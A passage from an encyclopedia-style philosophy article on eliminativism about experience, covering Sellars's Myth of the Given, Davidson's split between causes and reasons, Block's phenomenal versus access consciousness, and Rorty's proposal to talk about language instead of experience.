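# Eliminativism About Experience

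## What the eliminativist about experience wants to remove

Eliminativism about experience is a family of positions in the philosophy of mind and the theory of knowledge. Its defenders hold that narrower concepts can explain everything that the concept of experience explains, and that the concept confuses causing beliefs with justifying them. The view is related to eliminative materialism, the claim that some or all of the mental states that common sense recognises do not exist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism*, the main roots of that claim lie in mid-twentieth-century work by Wilfrid Sellars, W. V. O. Quine, Paul Feyerabend and Richard Rorty.

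Few philosophers accept eliminativism about experience as a whole. Robert Brandom comes closest, and his argument is about perception. Others who supply parts of the eliminativist's argument would remove only one of the things people call "experience" and keep the rest.

### Four meanings of "experience"

A shopper sees a ripe tomato. H. H. Price used the example of seeing a tomato in his book *Perception* (1932), and the New World Encyclopedia's *H. H. Price* quotes his opening: "When I see a tomato there is much that I can doubt." Someone who says the shopper is having an experience could mean any of four things.

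The word "experience" can refer to an episode, such as the few seconds someone spends looking at a tomato. No eliminativist denies that people live through experiences in this sense and remember them afterwards.

The word "experience" can also mean a state in which things seem a certain way. When a shopper looks at a tomato, it looks to her as though something red and round lies in front of her. It would look that way even if the tomato were wax, and it might still look that way after the stallholder told her so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Contents of Perception* describes the visual experience of a piano as conveying to the viewer that it has a certain shape, colour and texture, even if it lacks some of them.

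A third meaning is what it is like to be in that state. David Chalmers (1995), in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, groups "the felt quality of redness" with the sound of a clarinet, the smell of mothballs, pains and emotions, because there is something it is like to undergo each of them. The phrase "what it is like" comes from Thomas Nagel.

Finally, "experience" can mean evidence. If a friend asks the shopper why she believes there is a tomato on the stall, she will probably answer that she can see it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perceptual Experience and Perceptual Justification* (2015) starts from a similar case, in which a visual experience of a ripe lemon in a supermarket seems to make it reasonable to believe the lemon is there. Empiricists have often held that all knowledge of the world rests on experience in this sense.

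Some philosophers believe in sense data, a view described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *sense data*. They hold that when a tomato looks red and round, the viewer is directly aware of something that depends on her own mind and is itself red and round. One can reject sense data and still believe in experience in all four senses.

A perceptual experience is a state in which it seems to someone, through the senses, that things are a certain way. Philosophers commonly place it between sensory processing and belief. Byrne (2015), in *The epistemic significance of experience*, describes the usual picture as a chain in which an object affects the sense organs, processing in the brain extracts information, the subject has an experience as if something is the case, and the experience causes a belief. The main argument for separating the experience from the belief is that a suspicious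 perceiver can apparently have the experience and withhold the belief.

An experience is phenomenal if there is something it is like for the subject to have it. Many philosophers think that perceptual experiences are always phenomenal, but the definitions leave that open. Some authors use the word "experience" on its own in a less demanding sense than either definition. Irvine and Sprevak (2018), in *Eliminativism about consciousness*, follow Keith Frankish in using it for any mental state that is the direct output of a sensory system, whether or not the state has a feel. A philosopher who uses the word this way can deny that phenomenal experience exists and still say that people have experiences.

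### Phenomenal and access consciousness

Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, argues that the word "consciousness" has a similar fault. He calls consciousness a "mongrel concept" and compares the word to an expression, roughly "degree of heat", that seventeenth-century experimenters in Florence used for both heat and temperature. Source A came out hotter than source B when they tested whether each could melt paraffin, but source B came out hotter when they measured how much ice each could melt in a given time.

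Block separates phenomenal consciousness from access consciousness. Phenomenal consciousness is another name for phenomenal experience. Block admits that he cannot define it without circularity and can only point to it with synonyms and examples such as seeing, smelling and being in pain. A state is access-conscious when its content is available as a premise in reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech. Block does not require control of speech, because he wants to allow that chimpanzees have access-conscious states. The shopper's seeing is access-conscious because she can use what she sees to conclude that tomatoes are in season, reach for this one and ask its price. It is also phenomenally conscious because the red looks some way to her.

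Block lists three differences between phenomenal and access consciousness. First, a state is phenomenally conscious because of how it feels, and access-conscious because of what it represents. Second, access consciousness depends on what a representation does within a whole system, whereas Block thinks phenomenal consciousness is not a matter of function. Third, some kinds of state must have a particular feel, as pain must, while a thought that is accessible now may be inaccessible an hour later.

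Block also describes a case in which phenomenal consciousness might occur without access consciousness. A person deep in conversation realises at noon that a pneumatic drill has been roaring outside the window for some time. On Block's account, the person was phenomenally conscious of the noise all along but became access-conscious of it only at noon.

The distinction matters because an argument can begin with one notion and end with the other. Block's main example is blindsight, a condition in which people with damage to the primary visual cortex say that they see nothing in part of the visual field, yet some guess correctly what is there. They do not use this information in reasoning or planning. Several writers inferred that phenomenal consciousness must serve to make information available for such use. Block replies that the patients lack access as well as phenomenal consciousness, so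 they may fail to use the information simply because the machinery of access is missing.

Researchers still dispute how to understand the distinction between phenomenal consciousness and access. Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues (2025, *On a confusion about there being two types of consciousness*) propose that a state is conscious only if it has both phenomenality and access. Phillips (2026, *In defense of a distinction*) replies that a definition cannot settle whether phenomenal consciousness ever occurs without access. The arguments about experience depend only on the two concepts being different, which both sides accept.

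A philosophical zombie is an imagined creature that has no phenomenal experience but otherwise matches an ordinary person, in information processing on some versions and in every physical detail on others. A zombie shopper would pick out the ripe tomato and call it a vivid red, but there would be nothing it was like to be that shopper. Philosophers use zombies to ask whether phenomenal experience is anything more than the functions that go with it. Zombies do not bear directly on whether perceivers need an experience as a step toward belief because, as Byrne notes, a zombie still has that step or a counterpart of it.

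### Removing a thing and removing a way of talking

Irvine and Sprevak advise asking whether an eliminativist wants to remove an entity or a way of talking about it. Entity eliminativists claim that a supposed kind of thing does not exist. Discourse eliminativists claim that a way of talking and thinking should disappear from serious inquiry, whether or not its object exists.

Someone can deny that a thing exists without dropping it from science, or drop it from science without denying that it exists. The physicist Ernst Mach denied that atoms exist, holding that the atom "exists only in our understanding", but he wanted physicists to keep talking about atoms because it helped them predict and think. Some behaviourists accepted that conscious experience exists but kept it out of psychology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the similar example of weeds, which certainly exist,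 though botanists do not classify plants that way.

The two claims also need different arguments. An entity eliminativist must first agree with the believer on what the thing would be like if it existed, since otherwise they are only disagreeing about words, and must then show that nothing like that exists. A discourse eliminativist about experience must show what is wrong with the present way of talking about it and propose what investigators should say instead, because scientists rarely abandon a concept until they have a replacement.

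The two claims have had very different receptions. Galen Strawson wrote that eliminativists about phenomenal consciousness "seem to be out of their minds", and other critics in Irvine and Sprevak's survey are almost as harsh. Someone who thinks only that the theory of knowledge can do without perceptual experiences does not deny that people feel pain.

### Elimination, reduction and revision

A concept can change a great deal without being eliminated. A reduction identifies the thing with something described in more basic terms, while a revision keeps the concept but alters what it means or what it applies to. Physicists identified light with electromagnetic radiation and revised much of what people had believed about it, but they never concluded that there is no light. Demons, by contrast, were eliminated, because nothing in the modern understanding of schizophrenia or Tourette's syndrome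 resembles a malevolent spirit closely enough to count as what people had been talking about.

Quine doubted that elimination and reduction really differ. He asked whether a physicalist who speaks only of bodily states has denied that pain exists or explained what it is, and suggested that neither answer is better than the other. Rorty wavered similarly in his early work, writing both that sensations do not exist and that they are brain processes. William Lycan and George Pappas objected in 1972 that one cannot hold both claims.

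Brian Tomasik's *The Eliminativist Approach to Consciousness* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2014) compares consciousness to élan vital, the vital force that was supposed to set living things apart from dead matter. One can eliminate élan vital as an imprecise concept, reduce it to the set of properties that define life, or revise it to cover everything, on the ground that even atoms respond to stimuli and move towards equilibrium. Tomasik thinks that these three descriptions agree about the world and differ in wording and imagery, and that the same holds for consciousness. His eliminativism is about language, since he accepts that consciousness exists but wants to replace talk of it with more specific descriptions of mental operations.

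### Posits and explananda

Chalmers argues against comparing experience to élan vital by distinguishing a posit, which people introduce to explain something else, from an explanandum, which is the thing to be explained. Vitalists saw that organisms reproduce and adapt, doubted that physical mechanisms could do this, and posited a vital spirit to explain it. Biologists later explained reproduction and adaptation without the spirit, which removed the only reason to believe in it. The explanandum remained, since organisms still reproduce. Chalmers argues that experience is "an explanandum in its own right", so explaining other things could not make it redundant.

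Whether he is right may depend on the sense of "experience". If a philosopher inserts a perceptual experience between the light reaching the shopper's eye and her belief about the tomato to explain how the belief is justified, that experience looks like a posit. But the way the red looks to her seems to be among the things that need explaining. Illusionists, who hold that phenomenal properties do not exist, reply that the thing to explain is why these properties seem to exist.

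### The two arguments

The argument from confused roles concerns perceptual experience and its place in the theory of knowledge.

R1. Philosophers have used "perceptual experience" to mean a state that the world produces through the senses, that a person can be in without grasping any concepts, and that justifies beliefs.

R2. A state can justify a belief only if the person who is in it grasps the relevant concepts.

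R3. So nothing fits the whole description in R1.

R4. Sensory responses do the causing, perceptual judgements do the justifying, and perceptual knowledge requires no further state between them.

R5. So the theory of knowledge should replace the concept of perceptual experience with the concepts of a sensory response and a perceptual judgement.

The argument from explanatory dispensability covers phenomenal experience as well.

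D1. A posit belongs in serious inquiry only if it explains something that would otherwise go unexplained.

D2. Reliable responses to the environment, together with the ability to make judgements, explain perceptual knowledge without perceptual experience.

D3. Neural and functional states explain what people do, judge and report, including what they report about their feelings, without phenomenal experience.

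D4. Perceptual and phenomenal experience are posits, and neither is an explanandum that every theory must accommodate.

D5. So serious inquiry should drop the concept of experience.

D5 is a discourse eliminativist's conclusion. An entity eliminativist needs a further premise:

D6. If a posit explains nothing, it is reasonable to conclude that it does not exist.

Sellars accepts R2. He named the contrary belief, that merely having an experience can amount to knowledge or serve as evidence, the Myth of the Given. Donald Davidson holds a stricter version of R2, that only a belief can justify another belief, though he still holds that sensations cause beliefs. John McDowell accepts R2 but rejects R4. He thinks perceptual experiences already have conceptual content and can justify a judgement without being judgements themselves.

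Brandom, in *No Experience Necessary* (2000), accepts the whole argument from confused roles, along with D1 and D2. Borrowing a remark from Laplace, he says he has no need for the hypothesis of perceptual experience. His case does not rest on D3. He also claims Sellars as an ally on R4. McDowell (2018), in *Sellars and the Space of Reasons*, disputes this and argues that for Sellars experience does more than cause beliefs. Rorty sides with Brandom and wants philosophers to discuss language instead of experience.

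Byrne and Jack Lyons reach positions close to R4 without relying on R2. Byrne calls the step from experience to belief a myth, but he keeps experience and holds that when perception goes well, having an experience is a way of knowing. His earlier *Experience and Content* (2009) argued that philosophers should restate the view that perceptual experiences have representational content so that it no longer mentions "experiences". In *Two dogmas of empirical justification* (2020), Lyons doubts both that experiences justify perceptual beliefs and that people base such beliefs on them. He aims only to make readers agnostic on both points and does not deny that there are experiences.

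Illusionists accept D3 and D4. They deny that phenomenal properties exist but accept that people make judgements about them. Elizabeth Irvine argues that scientists should stop using consciousness as a scientific concept. This is a form of D5 that does not depend on D6. Chalmers rejects D4.

Daniel Dennett's view is easy to misclassify because he accepts conscious experience but denies that it has qualia, the felt qualities that philosophers ascribe to it. In 1988 he wrote, "I don't deny the reality of conscious experience," and in 1991 he wrote of qualia, "I am denying that there are any such properties." The two statements are compatible on his account. He grants that when a tomato looks red to a shopper, some property of something happening in her makes this true, but he denies that this property is anything like what philosophers have meant by "qualia".

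## Does the concept of experience confuse causing a belief with justifying it?

The argument from confused roles comes mainly from Sellars and Davidson, who hold that sensations cause beliefs but cannot justify them. Sellars adds that philosophers missed this because they used one concept, the sense datum, for both what causes a belief and what justifies it.

### A crossbreed of two ideas

In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind*, delivered as lectures in London in March 1956, Sellars attacks the idea that something is "given" to the mind as a starting point for knowledge. He begins with sense data, as a first step towards criticising every version of it. He does not deny that people can see that something is so without inferring it.

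Wilfrid Sellars calls the classical sense datum "a mongrel resulting from a crossbreeding of two ideas". The first is that people and animals have inner episodes, such as sensations of red, which require no learning and which people need in order to see that a surface is red. The second is that people have inner episodes of knowing without inference that something is red, and that these episodes provide the evidence for everything else they know about the world.

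The idea of sensations is part of the scientific explanation of perception. A person can seem to see a red triangular object when nothing is there, or when the thing in front of her is neither red nor triangular. To explain why this is so much like seeing one, a theorist supposes that she has a sensation "of a red triangle" in both cases. A red triangular object usually causes such a sensation, though other things can, and nothing in this explanation makes the sensation a piece of knowledge.

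The idea of non-inferential knowings comes from a search for secure foundations for knowledge. Any seeing may turn out to have been a mistake, and the perceiver can find no mark that separates the accurate cases from the mistaken ones. Sensations seemed safer to philosophers because nobody can have a false one. Sellars replies that if it makes no sense to call a sensation false, it makes no sense to call it true either. A sneeze cannot be false, but that does not make it knowledge. He thinks grammar encouraged philosophers to treat sensations as knowledge, since "a sensation of a red triangle" sounds like "a thought of a celestial city", and a thought is about something.

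### Sensing, knowing and learning

Sellars supports the diagnosis with a set of three claims. He uses the term "sense content" for what a person senses, such as a patch of red. According to Sellars, classical sense-datum theorists were committed to all of the following:

A. Anyone who senses a red sense content knows, without inference, that it is red.

B. Nobody has to learn how to sense sense contents.

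C. People have to learn how to know that something is of a certain kind.

These claims form an inconsistent triad, meaning any two rule out the third. If A and B are true, a newborn who senses red already knows that something is red, but according to C, no one can know this without learning.

Each claim was attractive. A let sensing serve as a foundation for knowledge. B seemed obvious because theorists thought of sensing as little more than being conscious, as a newborn baby is and someone who has been knocked out is not. C expressed the usual empiricist view that sorting things into kinds requires concepts, which people acquire.

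Each claim is also hard to give up. A theorist who rejects B can no longer say that sense contents are what people ordinarily call sensations, afterimages, tickles and itches. Rejecting C means abandoning a central part of empiricism. A theorist who rejects A, as Sellars does, must accept that sensing, though perhaps necessary for knowledge, is not itself knowledge.

The triad does not settle whether sensations justify beliefs. Someone could agree that a sensation is not a piece of knowledge and still hold that having one makes a belief reasonable. To rule out that view, Sellars needs an account of what justification requires.

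### The space of reasons

Sellars gives that account by asking when a report such as "This is green", spoken or thought, expresses knowledge. On one proposal, which Price had criticised as the "thermometer view", the report expresses knowledge if it comes from a tendency to say "This is green" when and only when one is looking at something green in standard conditions.

Sellars sees two hurdles for this proposal. First, the report must have some authority, which reliability may provide. If a person says "This is green" only in front of green things, a listener can infer from her remark that something green is there. Second, the speaker must recognise this authority. Unlike a thermometer, which has no knowledge of its own reliability, she must know that remarks like hers are reliable signs of green things in conditions like these.

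It follows that nobody can know a single fact by observation without knowing a good deal else. This appears to start a regress, because people learn by observation that their reports are reliable, and each of those observations would have required earlier knowledge of the same sort. Sellars answers that the speaker only needs the knowledge now. She can remember having said "green" in front of green things as a child, even if she did not know then that they were green.

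This answer depends on a claim about the word "knowledge". Sellars argues that to call a state knowledge is to place it in the space of reasons, the practice "of justifying and being able to justify what one says", rather than to describe it empirically. Someone could therefore know every cause and effect of a state without having said whether it is knowledge.

The Myth of the Given, in its central form, is the belief that there are nonverbal episodes that justify themselves and, in turn, everything else a person knows. Sellars calls these supposed episodes the "unmoved movers" of empirical knowledge. He accepts that some knowledge is non-inferential. A speaker who says "This is green" has not inferred it, although she could not know it without knowing other things. He also grants that other beliefs depend on observation reports, but argues that these reports depend, in a different way, on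 other beliefs.

### Retreating to how things look

A philosopher might give up sense data and base knowledge on how things look instead. Even if the shopper's tomato is wax, it looks red to her, and it seems she can hardly be wrong about that.

Sellars answers with a story about John, a necktie seller who has only ever looked at things in ordinary conditions. After his shop gets electric lighting, John tells a customer that a tie is green. The customer takes him outside, where the tie turns out to be blue. John learns to stop himself from saying "It is green" indoors and to say "It looks green" instead.

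Sellars thinks John has learned to withhold his endorsement of a claim rather than to report a new and safer kind of fact. When John says he *sees* that the tie is green, he attributes to his experience the claim that the tie is green, and he endorses that claim. When he says the tie *looks* green, he attributes the same claim to his experience without endorsing it. To say this, he must already know what it is for a tie to be green and that daylight is better than electric light for telling. Reports of how things look therefore depend on many concepts, so people cannot first acquire those concepts from such reports.

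William Alston believed that Sellars had confused a report with the thing reported. In *Sellars and the "Myth of the Given"*, Alston (2002) defends the theory of appearing, on which an object's looking a certain way to someone is a basic relation between the two. A fruit can look like a mango to someone who has never heard of mangoes. Alston also describes someone who thinks about the trees in her front yard with her eyes shut, then opens them and finds the trees present to her. He holds that this presence distinguishes perception from thought and needs no concepts.

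On this view, looking green need not be a conceptual state, even if Sellars is right that nobody can have the concept of looking green without the concept of being green. Alston points out that nobody can have the concept of a digestive tract without the concept of digestion, but the digestive tract does not use concepts.

Alston's objection succeeds against the inference from the concept to the state. Sellars had another argument that looks are conceptual. He claimed that a thing can look red without looking any particular shade of red, just as someone can believe that a monument is tall without believing it is any particular height. Alston replies that every look has a definite shade, which the perceiver may fail to notice or lack the concepts to record.

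None of this yet shows that looks can justify beliefs. Liang (2006), in *Phenomenal Character and the Myth of the Given*, argues that a follower of Sellars can admit that looks have a phenomenal character without accepting anything nonconceptual that is Given. Sellars thought that there was more to seeing a green tie than making a claim about it, and he called the rest an "impression". Sellars and Alston agree that perception has a nonconceptual part but disagree about whether that part can support a belief.

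### Davidson's version

Davidson distinguished causes from reasons more sharply in *A Coherence Theory of Truth and Knowledge* (1983). Howard-Snyder quotes and analyses the main passage in *On an 'Unintelligible' Idea*. Davidson says that a sensation is not a belief or any other propositional attitude (a state such as believing or hoping that something is so), so it cannot stand in a logical relation to a belief. A sensation can cause a belief, but saying what caused a belief does not explain why anyone is justified in holding it. Davidson concludes that only another belief can be a reason for a belief.

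The obvious reply is that seeming to see a green light flash gives a person a reason to believe that a green light is flashing. According to Michael Ayers's *Sense Experience, Concepts and Content*, Davidson answers that the reason is her *belief* that she is having this sensation. On this view, she infers one belief from another, and the sensation itself plays no part in the justification. Davidson asks whether the sensation would still justify her belief about the light if she believed that she was not having the sensation.

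Ayers thinks the answer depends on how we fill in the case. Perhaps she resembles a blindsight patient, who can guess that a light is flashing without seeming to see it. The patient lacks visual awareness of the light, and believing that he was having a visual sensation would not give it to him. Or perhaps she has forgotten what green looks like. Then she may have good visual grounds for a belief that she fails to form. A belief about her own sensation does not play the role that Davidson assigns to it in either case.

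Davidson also argued that nobody can check beliefs against the world through experience, because nobody can get outside her own skin to find out what is causing her sensations. Howard-Snyder contrasts this with an example from Moritz Schlick, a member of the Vienna Circle. Schlick read in his Baedeker guidebook that a cathedral had two spires, went to look, and found that it did. He saw no difficulty in comparing a sentence with a cathedral. Howard-Snyder adds that Davidson never explains why a person must find out what is causing her experience before it can justify her belief.

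### The joint argument

Sellars and Davidson differ in detail, but one can combine their arguments as follows.

C1. People have sensations without needing any concepts.

C2. A state that requires no concepts does not represent anything as being so.

C3. Only a state that represents something as being so can be a person's reason for a belief.

C4. Only a person's reasons can justify her beliefs.

C5. So sensations cannot justify beliefs, although they can cause them.

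C6. Philosophers have used "experience" for a single state that requires no concepts and that justifies beliefs.

C7. So nothing is an experience in that sense.

C2, C3 and C4 together spell out the idea behind R2, that a state can justify a belief only if the person in that state grasps the relevant concepts. Davidson would replace C3 with the stronger claim that only a belief can be a reason.

C1 is hard to dispute, at least for pains and tickles. C6, a claim about the history of philosophy, is more open to doubt than its role in the argument suggests. Sellars concedes that not every classical sense-datum theorist made all the mistakes he describes, and Alston doubts that many of them confused awareness of a thing with knowledge of a fact about it. If some philosophers used "experience" for a state that already involves concepts, C7 does not apply to them. Most of the debate, however, concerns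 the premises about justification.

### Can a cause justify without being a reason?

Reliabilists reject C4. They hold that a belief can be justified, or amount to knowledge, because it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. The person need not have a reason for the belief or know anything about the process.

Howard-Snyder agrees with Davidson that an experience does not justify a belief merely by causing it, but he denies that anyone said it did. Philosophers who think experience justifies beliefs always add a further condition. Some require that the experience be part of a reliable process, others that it make the belief very likely to be true, or that the truth of the belief be the best explanation of the experience. The relation between an experience and a belief can therefore be more than causal.

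Alston makes the same point against Sellars, asking of the causal and justifying roles, "But why shouldn't it be both?" If a person believes an animal is a rabbit because it looks like one, that explanation helps show that her belief is justified, whereas tracing the belief to paranoia would show the opposite. Alston thinks the justifying role even depends on the causal one, since how the animal looks would hardly justify her belief if something else had produced it.

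The reliabilist's reply removes the quick argument from causation but leaves Sellars's second hurdle, the demand that a person recognise the authority of her own reports. Alston had already challenged this demand in *What's Wrong with Immediate Knowledge?* (1983), with the example of a being too unsophisticated to give any reasons. This being could apparently still know that there is a tree in front of him, simply because he forms the belief by normal perception in normal circumstances.

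In the 2002 paper, Alston suggests that Sellars confused being justified in a belief with justifying it to someone. A person who defends a belief must cite other beliefs to support it, but she may be justified without ever defending it. Howard-Snyder compares this with moral justification. When someone defends what she did, she points out that her act was already justified before she spoke.

This distinction makes C4 look too demanding but does not refute it. Sellars requires only that a person be able to defend her belief, not that she has done so, and he can point to the thermometer as something that is reliable but has no knowledge. Alston's unsophisticated perceiver differs from a thermometer because he has beliefs. The dispute therefore depends on whether a creature that can give no reasons has beliefs at all, or only responses that resemble them. Sellars held that awareness of things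 as belonging to certain kinds comes with learning a language, so he would doubt that the unsophisticated perceiver believes that there is a *tree* in front of him. Anyone who thinks infants and animals have beliefs will side with Alston.

Reliabilism may not help those who believe in experience. If reliability justifies a belief, an experience matters to the justification only as part of the reliable process. A process that led from the eye to the belief without any experience could be just as reliable, and the belief it produced would be just as well justified. So a reliabilist can reject C4 and still not need the concept of experience in the theory of knowledge.

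### Can an experience support a belief by its content?

McDowell keeps C3 and C4 but denies that perceptual experience is the concept-free state that C1 and C2 describe. As Howard-Snyder summarises the view, a person takes in facts in perceptual experience and affirms them in belief. If so, the shopper's experience has the content that there is a red tomato in front of her and can support the belief that there is one.

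Davidson replied that the content she takes in has no subjective probability, meaning she has no degree of confidence in it until she believes or doubts it. He could not see how an attitude that gives a proposition no probability could pass any on to a belief. Howard-Snyder objects that this argument begs the question. By definition, only belief, disbelief and being evenly undecided have a subjective probability, so anyone who assumes that a justifying state must have one has already assumed that experiences do not justify.

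The objection is sound, and it leaves Davidson's stronger version of C3 with little support. It does not affect C3 itself, which requires only that a reason represent something as being so.

Howard-Snyder attacks C3 with an example. His wife pinches him, he feels a little pain, and he believes that he feels pain. Even if the pain represents nothing, its presence makes his belief extremely likely to be true. He concludes that a state without propositional content can make a belief more likely to be true, which is what a justifying state must do on one common view of justification. On another view, a person is justified if she has violated no intellectual duty. A state then need not make her belief more likely to be true in order to justify it, and Davidson's argument fails for a different reason.

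The pinch example shows that things other than propositions can make a belief more likely to be true. A defender of C3 can answer that this is not the same as being someone's reason for the belief. Smoke behind a house makes a fire likely, but it gives a person in the kitchen who hasn't noticed it no reason to believe there is one. Howard-Snyder can reply that a person cannot fail to notice a pain in this way, because to have a pain is to feel it. That may be true of pains, but whether it also holds for the looks of tomatoes and ties depends on what kind of awareness a look involves, and Sellars and Alston had already disagreed about that.

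Ayers rejects an assumption that he thinks Davidson and McDowell share, that whatever supports a belief must have propositional content. He argues that photographs are a counterexample. Suppose a photograph shows someone on the ground shooting at President Kennedy. If the photograph is genuine, it supports the claim that someone shot at him from the ground. Someone defending the claim can hold up the picture and point at the gunman. According to Ayers, it would be odd to object that a photograph cannot support a belief because it is not itself a belief. Similarly, a person who says "I saw it happen" draws attention to what supports her belief and does not offer a premise from which she inferred it.

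Ayers acknowledges that a photograph supports a claim only for someone who has reason to trust it, while people normally accept what their senses present without checking whether to trust them. The eliminativist can point to another difference. People look at photographs and judge what they show, and it is natural to say that this judgement is what enters their reasoning. Nobody looks at her own experience in that way. So the analogy helps only if an experience supports a belief without a further judgement about what it shows, which Sellars and Davidson deny.

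Ayers gives a better example of something that supports a belief without being a judgement. A woman glimpses a figure gliding through a ruined chapel and decides that she imagined it, but the figure is really a man in fancy dress playing a prank. Ayers argues that the woman sees the man and is aware of him, although she judges that nobody is there. If so, she has grounds for believing that someone is there, even though she doesn't believe it.

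### Impressions as theoretical posits

Sellars thought that sensations would still exist if philosophers stopped treating them as evidence. He ends *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* with a myth to show how people could come to speak of private episodes without anything being Given.

The story begins in prehistory, among people whose language describes public objects and behaviour but has no words for thoughts or sensations. Sellars allows that they can also say what each other's remarks mean and whether they are true. A genius named Jones notices that people act intelligently even when they are silent, and proposes that inner episodes similar to speech, which he calls thoughts, cause their behaviour. Others learn to apply the theory to their neighbours and then to themselves. In time, with Jones's encouragement, a man named Dick can say what he is thinking without first observing his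 own behaviour.

Jones then develops a theory of perception. He proposes that when objects act on the eyes and other parts of the body, the end result is an inner state that he calls an impression. His model for an impression is a replica inside the perceiver, so the model for an impression of a red triangle is something like a red triangular wafer. He limits the comparison, much as a physicist might compare molecules to tiny balls while denying that they have a colour. An impression is a state of the perceiver, not an object inside her, and it is not literally red or triangular. The comparison holds in that impressions resemble and differ from one another in a pattern that matches that of visible colours and shapes.

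Finally, Jones trains people to report their impressions directly. They learn to say "I have the impression of a red triangle" when, according to the theory, they have one. From then on, each person can report her own impressions in a way that nobody else can, but the concept she uses is public, and other people can have evidence that she is applying it correctly.

Sellars therefore posits impressions to explain why seeing a green tie is so much like mistaking a blue tie for a green one under electric light, even though only the first tie is green. Carl Sachs describes sensations in this tradition as causal, not epistemic, intermediaries between people and things. Chalmers would object that experience is not something we posit. Sellars would reply that noticing a sort of thing requires already having the concept of it, so people cannot first acquire the concept of an impression by noticing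 their impressions.

McDowell instead objects to Sellars's sensations, which he has called "idle wheels". In his view, the claims contained in an experience already account for its bearing on belief, so a separate layer of sensation isn't needed. He also worries that this layer would split experience into two unrelated parts and, by giving the senses a contribution of their own, bring back the Myth of the Given.

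The complaint is fair if the task is to say what justifies a belief, since Sellars's impressions were never meant to do that. It is less convincing if the task is explanation. John's experience of the blue tie indoors contains the claim that the tie is green, but a thought he had about the tie in the dark might contain the same claim. Sellars posits impressions partly because something has to distinguish the experience from the thought. McDowell can say that an experience presents its content in a different way than a thought does, but then he has to explain what that way is.

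### Splitting a concept and dropping it

If the joint argument succeeds, no single state both requires no concepts and justifies beliefs (C7). But C7 could be true even if people have one state that requires no concepts and another that justifies beliefs, and even if an adequate theory must mention both.

The normal remedy for a concept that confuses two things is to divide it. The Florentine experimenters Block discusses did not distinguish heat from temperature, and physicists who saw the confusion kept both quantities and gave them separate names. Sellars treats the concept of a sense datum in the same way. He describes the two ideas that went into it, then proposes to work out how to combine "that which survives criticism in each". In his own account, a person who sees that a tomato is red makes a claim, which belongs to the space of reasons, and has an impression, which belongs to the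 explanation of perception. He rejects sense data and self-justifying episodes of awareness, but he keeps sensations and perceptual claims, and he keeps the word "experience" for the state that combines them.

Davidson keeps less, since he gives the senses no part in justification beyond causing beliefs, but even his argument assumes that there are sensations.

Eliminativists must also claim that inquiry can do without experience once the two roles have been separated. In the argument from confused roles, this premise is R4, the claim that sensory responses and perceptual judgements are enough for perceptual knowledge. The charge of confusion does not support R4, because a confused concept may combine two things that nobody can do without, as the Florentine concept did. Concepts can also turn out to have no use even when they are perfectly clear.

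The eliminativist has to defend R4 on both causation and justification. On causation, she must explain why a blue tie under electric light strikes John much as a green one would, without appealing to any state that deserves to be called an experience. On justification, she must account for the woman in the chapel, who responded to the man with her senses but judged that he was not there. Either the woman had no grounds for believing he was there, or a sensory response can be a ground without being a judgement, or something other than responses and judgements gave her grounds.

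## Rorty's proposal to replace talk of experience with talk of language

Richard Rorty proposed that philosophers stop discussing experience and discuss language instead. In his view, physical causes explain how people form their beliefs, and a community's standards determine whether those beliefs are justified, so philosophers don't need the concept of experience to account for either. He addressed the proposal mainly to other pragmatists, members of an American tradition that judges ideas by the difference they make in practice. Many of them resisted it because William James and John Dewey, two of the tradition's founders, had put experience at the centre of their philosophy.

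### What Dewey meant by experience

Dewey used "experience" to mean "interactions between a human organism and its environment", as Ruth Anna Putnam puts it in *Taking Pragmatism Seriously*, rather than a private inner state. On this account, a shopper's experience of a tomato includes seeing it, squeezing it and asking its price, and the tomato itself is part of the experience.

Dewey explained this usage in *The Unfinished Introduction*, which he began in 1949 for a reissue of his book *Experience and Nature* (1925). He had used the word "experience" for every way in which people, who are part of nature, deal with the rest of nature, including daydreams and errors as well as the arts, inventions and tested knowledge. He knew that psychologists meant something narrower. A standard dictionary of the time gave "Consciousness as a process taking place in time" as the word's primary definition,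 and Dewey asked his readers to keep to the ordinary meaning.

Dewey modeled experience on the experiment. According to him, philosophers before Galileo thought of experience as accumulated habit, like that of a physician who has found that a remedy works but does not know why. An experimenter, by contrast, acts on a tentative idea to discover something new. Experience of this kind takes time and requires action, so it does not obviously fit R1's description of a state that the world produces in someone through the senses.

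In January 1951, aged 91, Dewey wrote that if he were writing *Experience and Nature* again, he would call it *Culture and Nature* and "abandon the term 'experience'". People had come to identify experience with something mental and private, and he no longer expected them to understand it any other way. He used "culture" in the anthropological sense, which includes tools, houses, techniques, beliefs and values.

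Rorty opens his essay "Dewey's Metaphysics" with Dewey's wish to replace "experience" with "culture" in the title of *Experience and Nature*. The wish supports Rorty's complaint that the word "experience" misleads people, but Dewey's reasons were historical. He still thought there was much to be said for the word on theoretical grounds. He also wanted to keep the concept, and chose "culture" because it could convey what he called "my philosophy of experience". He didn't propose to replace experience with language, since a culture contains roads and weapons as well as sentences.

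### Causes, reasons and conversation

Rorty argues for his proposal partly through a history of the concept of experience, which Koopman (2011) reconstructs in *Rorty's Linguistic Turn*. Descartes pictured the mind as an inner theatre, and Locke explained how the senses fill it. According to Locke, things act on the senses and cause simple ideas, such as the idea of red, and people then reason from these ideas. Since nobody reaches a simple idea by reasoning, no mistake in reasoning can have produced it, which made simple ideas look like safe premises for everything else.

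Rorty replies that explaining how the world causes an idea does not show what the idea entitles anyone to believe. In Koopman's example, rain causes a man to believe that the gods are conspiring against him, but a meteorologist would not accept the rain as a reason for his belief.

Rorty takes from Sellars the view that only something with conceptual content can justify a belief, and from W. V. O. Quine the view that what stimulates the senses can always be classified in more than one way. Quine imagines a linguist who hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The linguist could translate the word as "rabbit", but "stage in the life of a rabbit" would fit the same observations. Rorty concludes that a belief gets its support from many other beliefs at once, and that people justify beliefs by satisfying one another. He writes that there are "no constraints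 on inquiry save conversational ones".

Rorty accepts that the world influences what people think. As Tartaglia explains in *Are Causal Pressures Part of the Way the World Is?*, Rorty holds that once people have a language, the world causes them to accept some sentences and reject others, without giving them reasons to do so.

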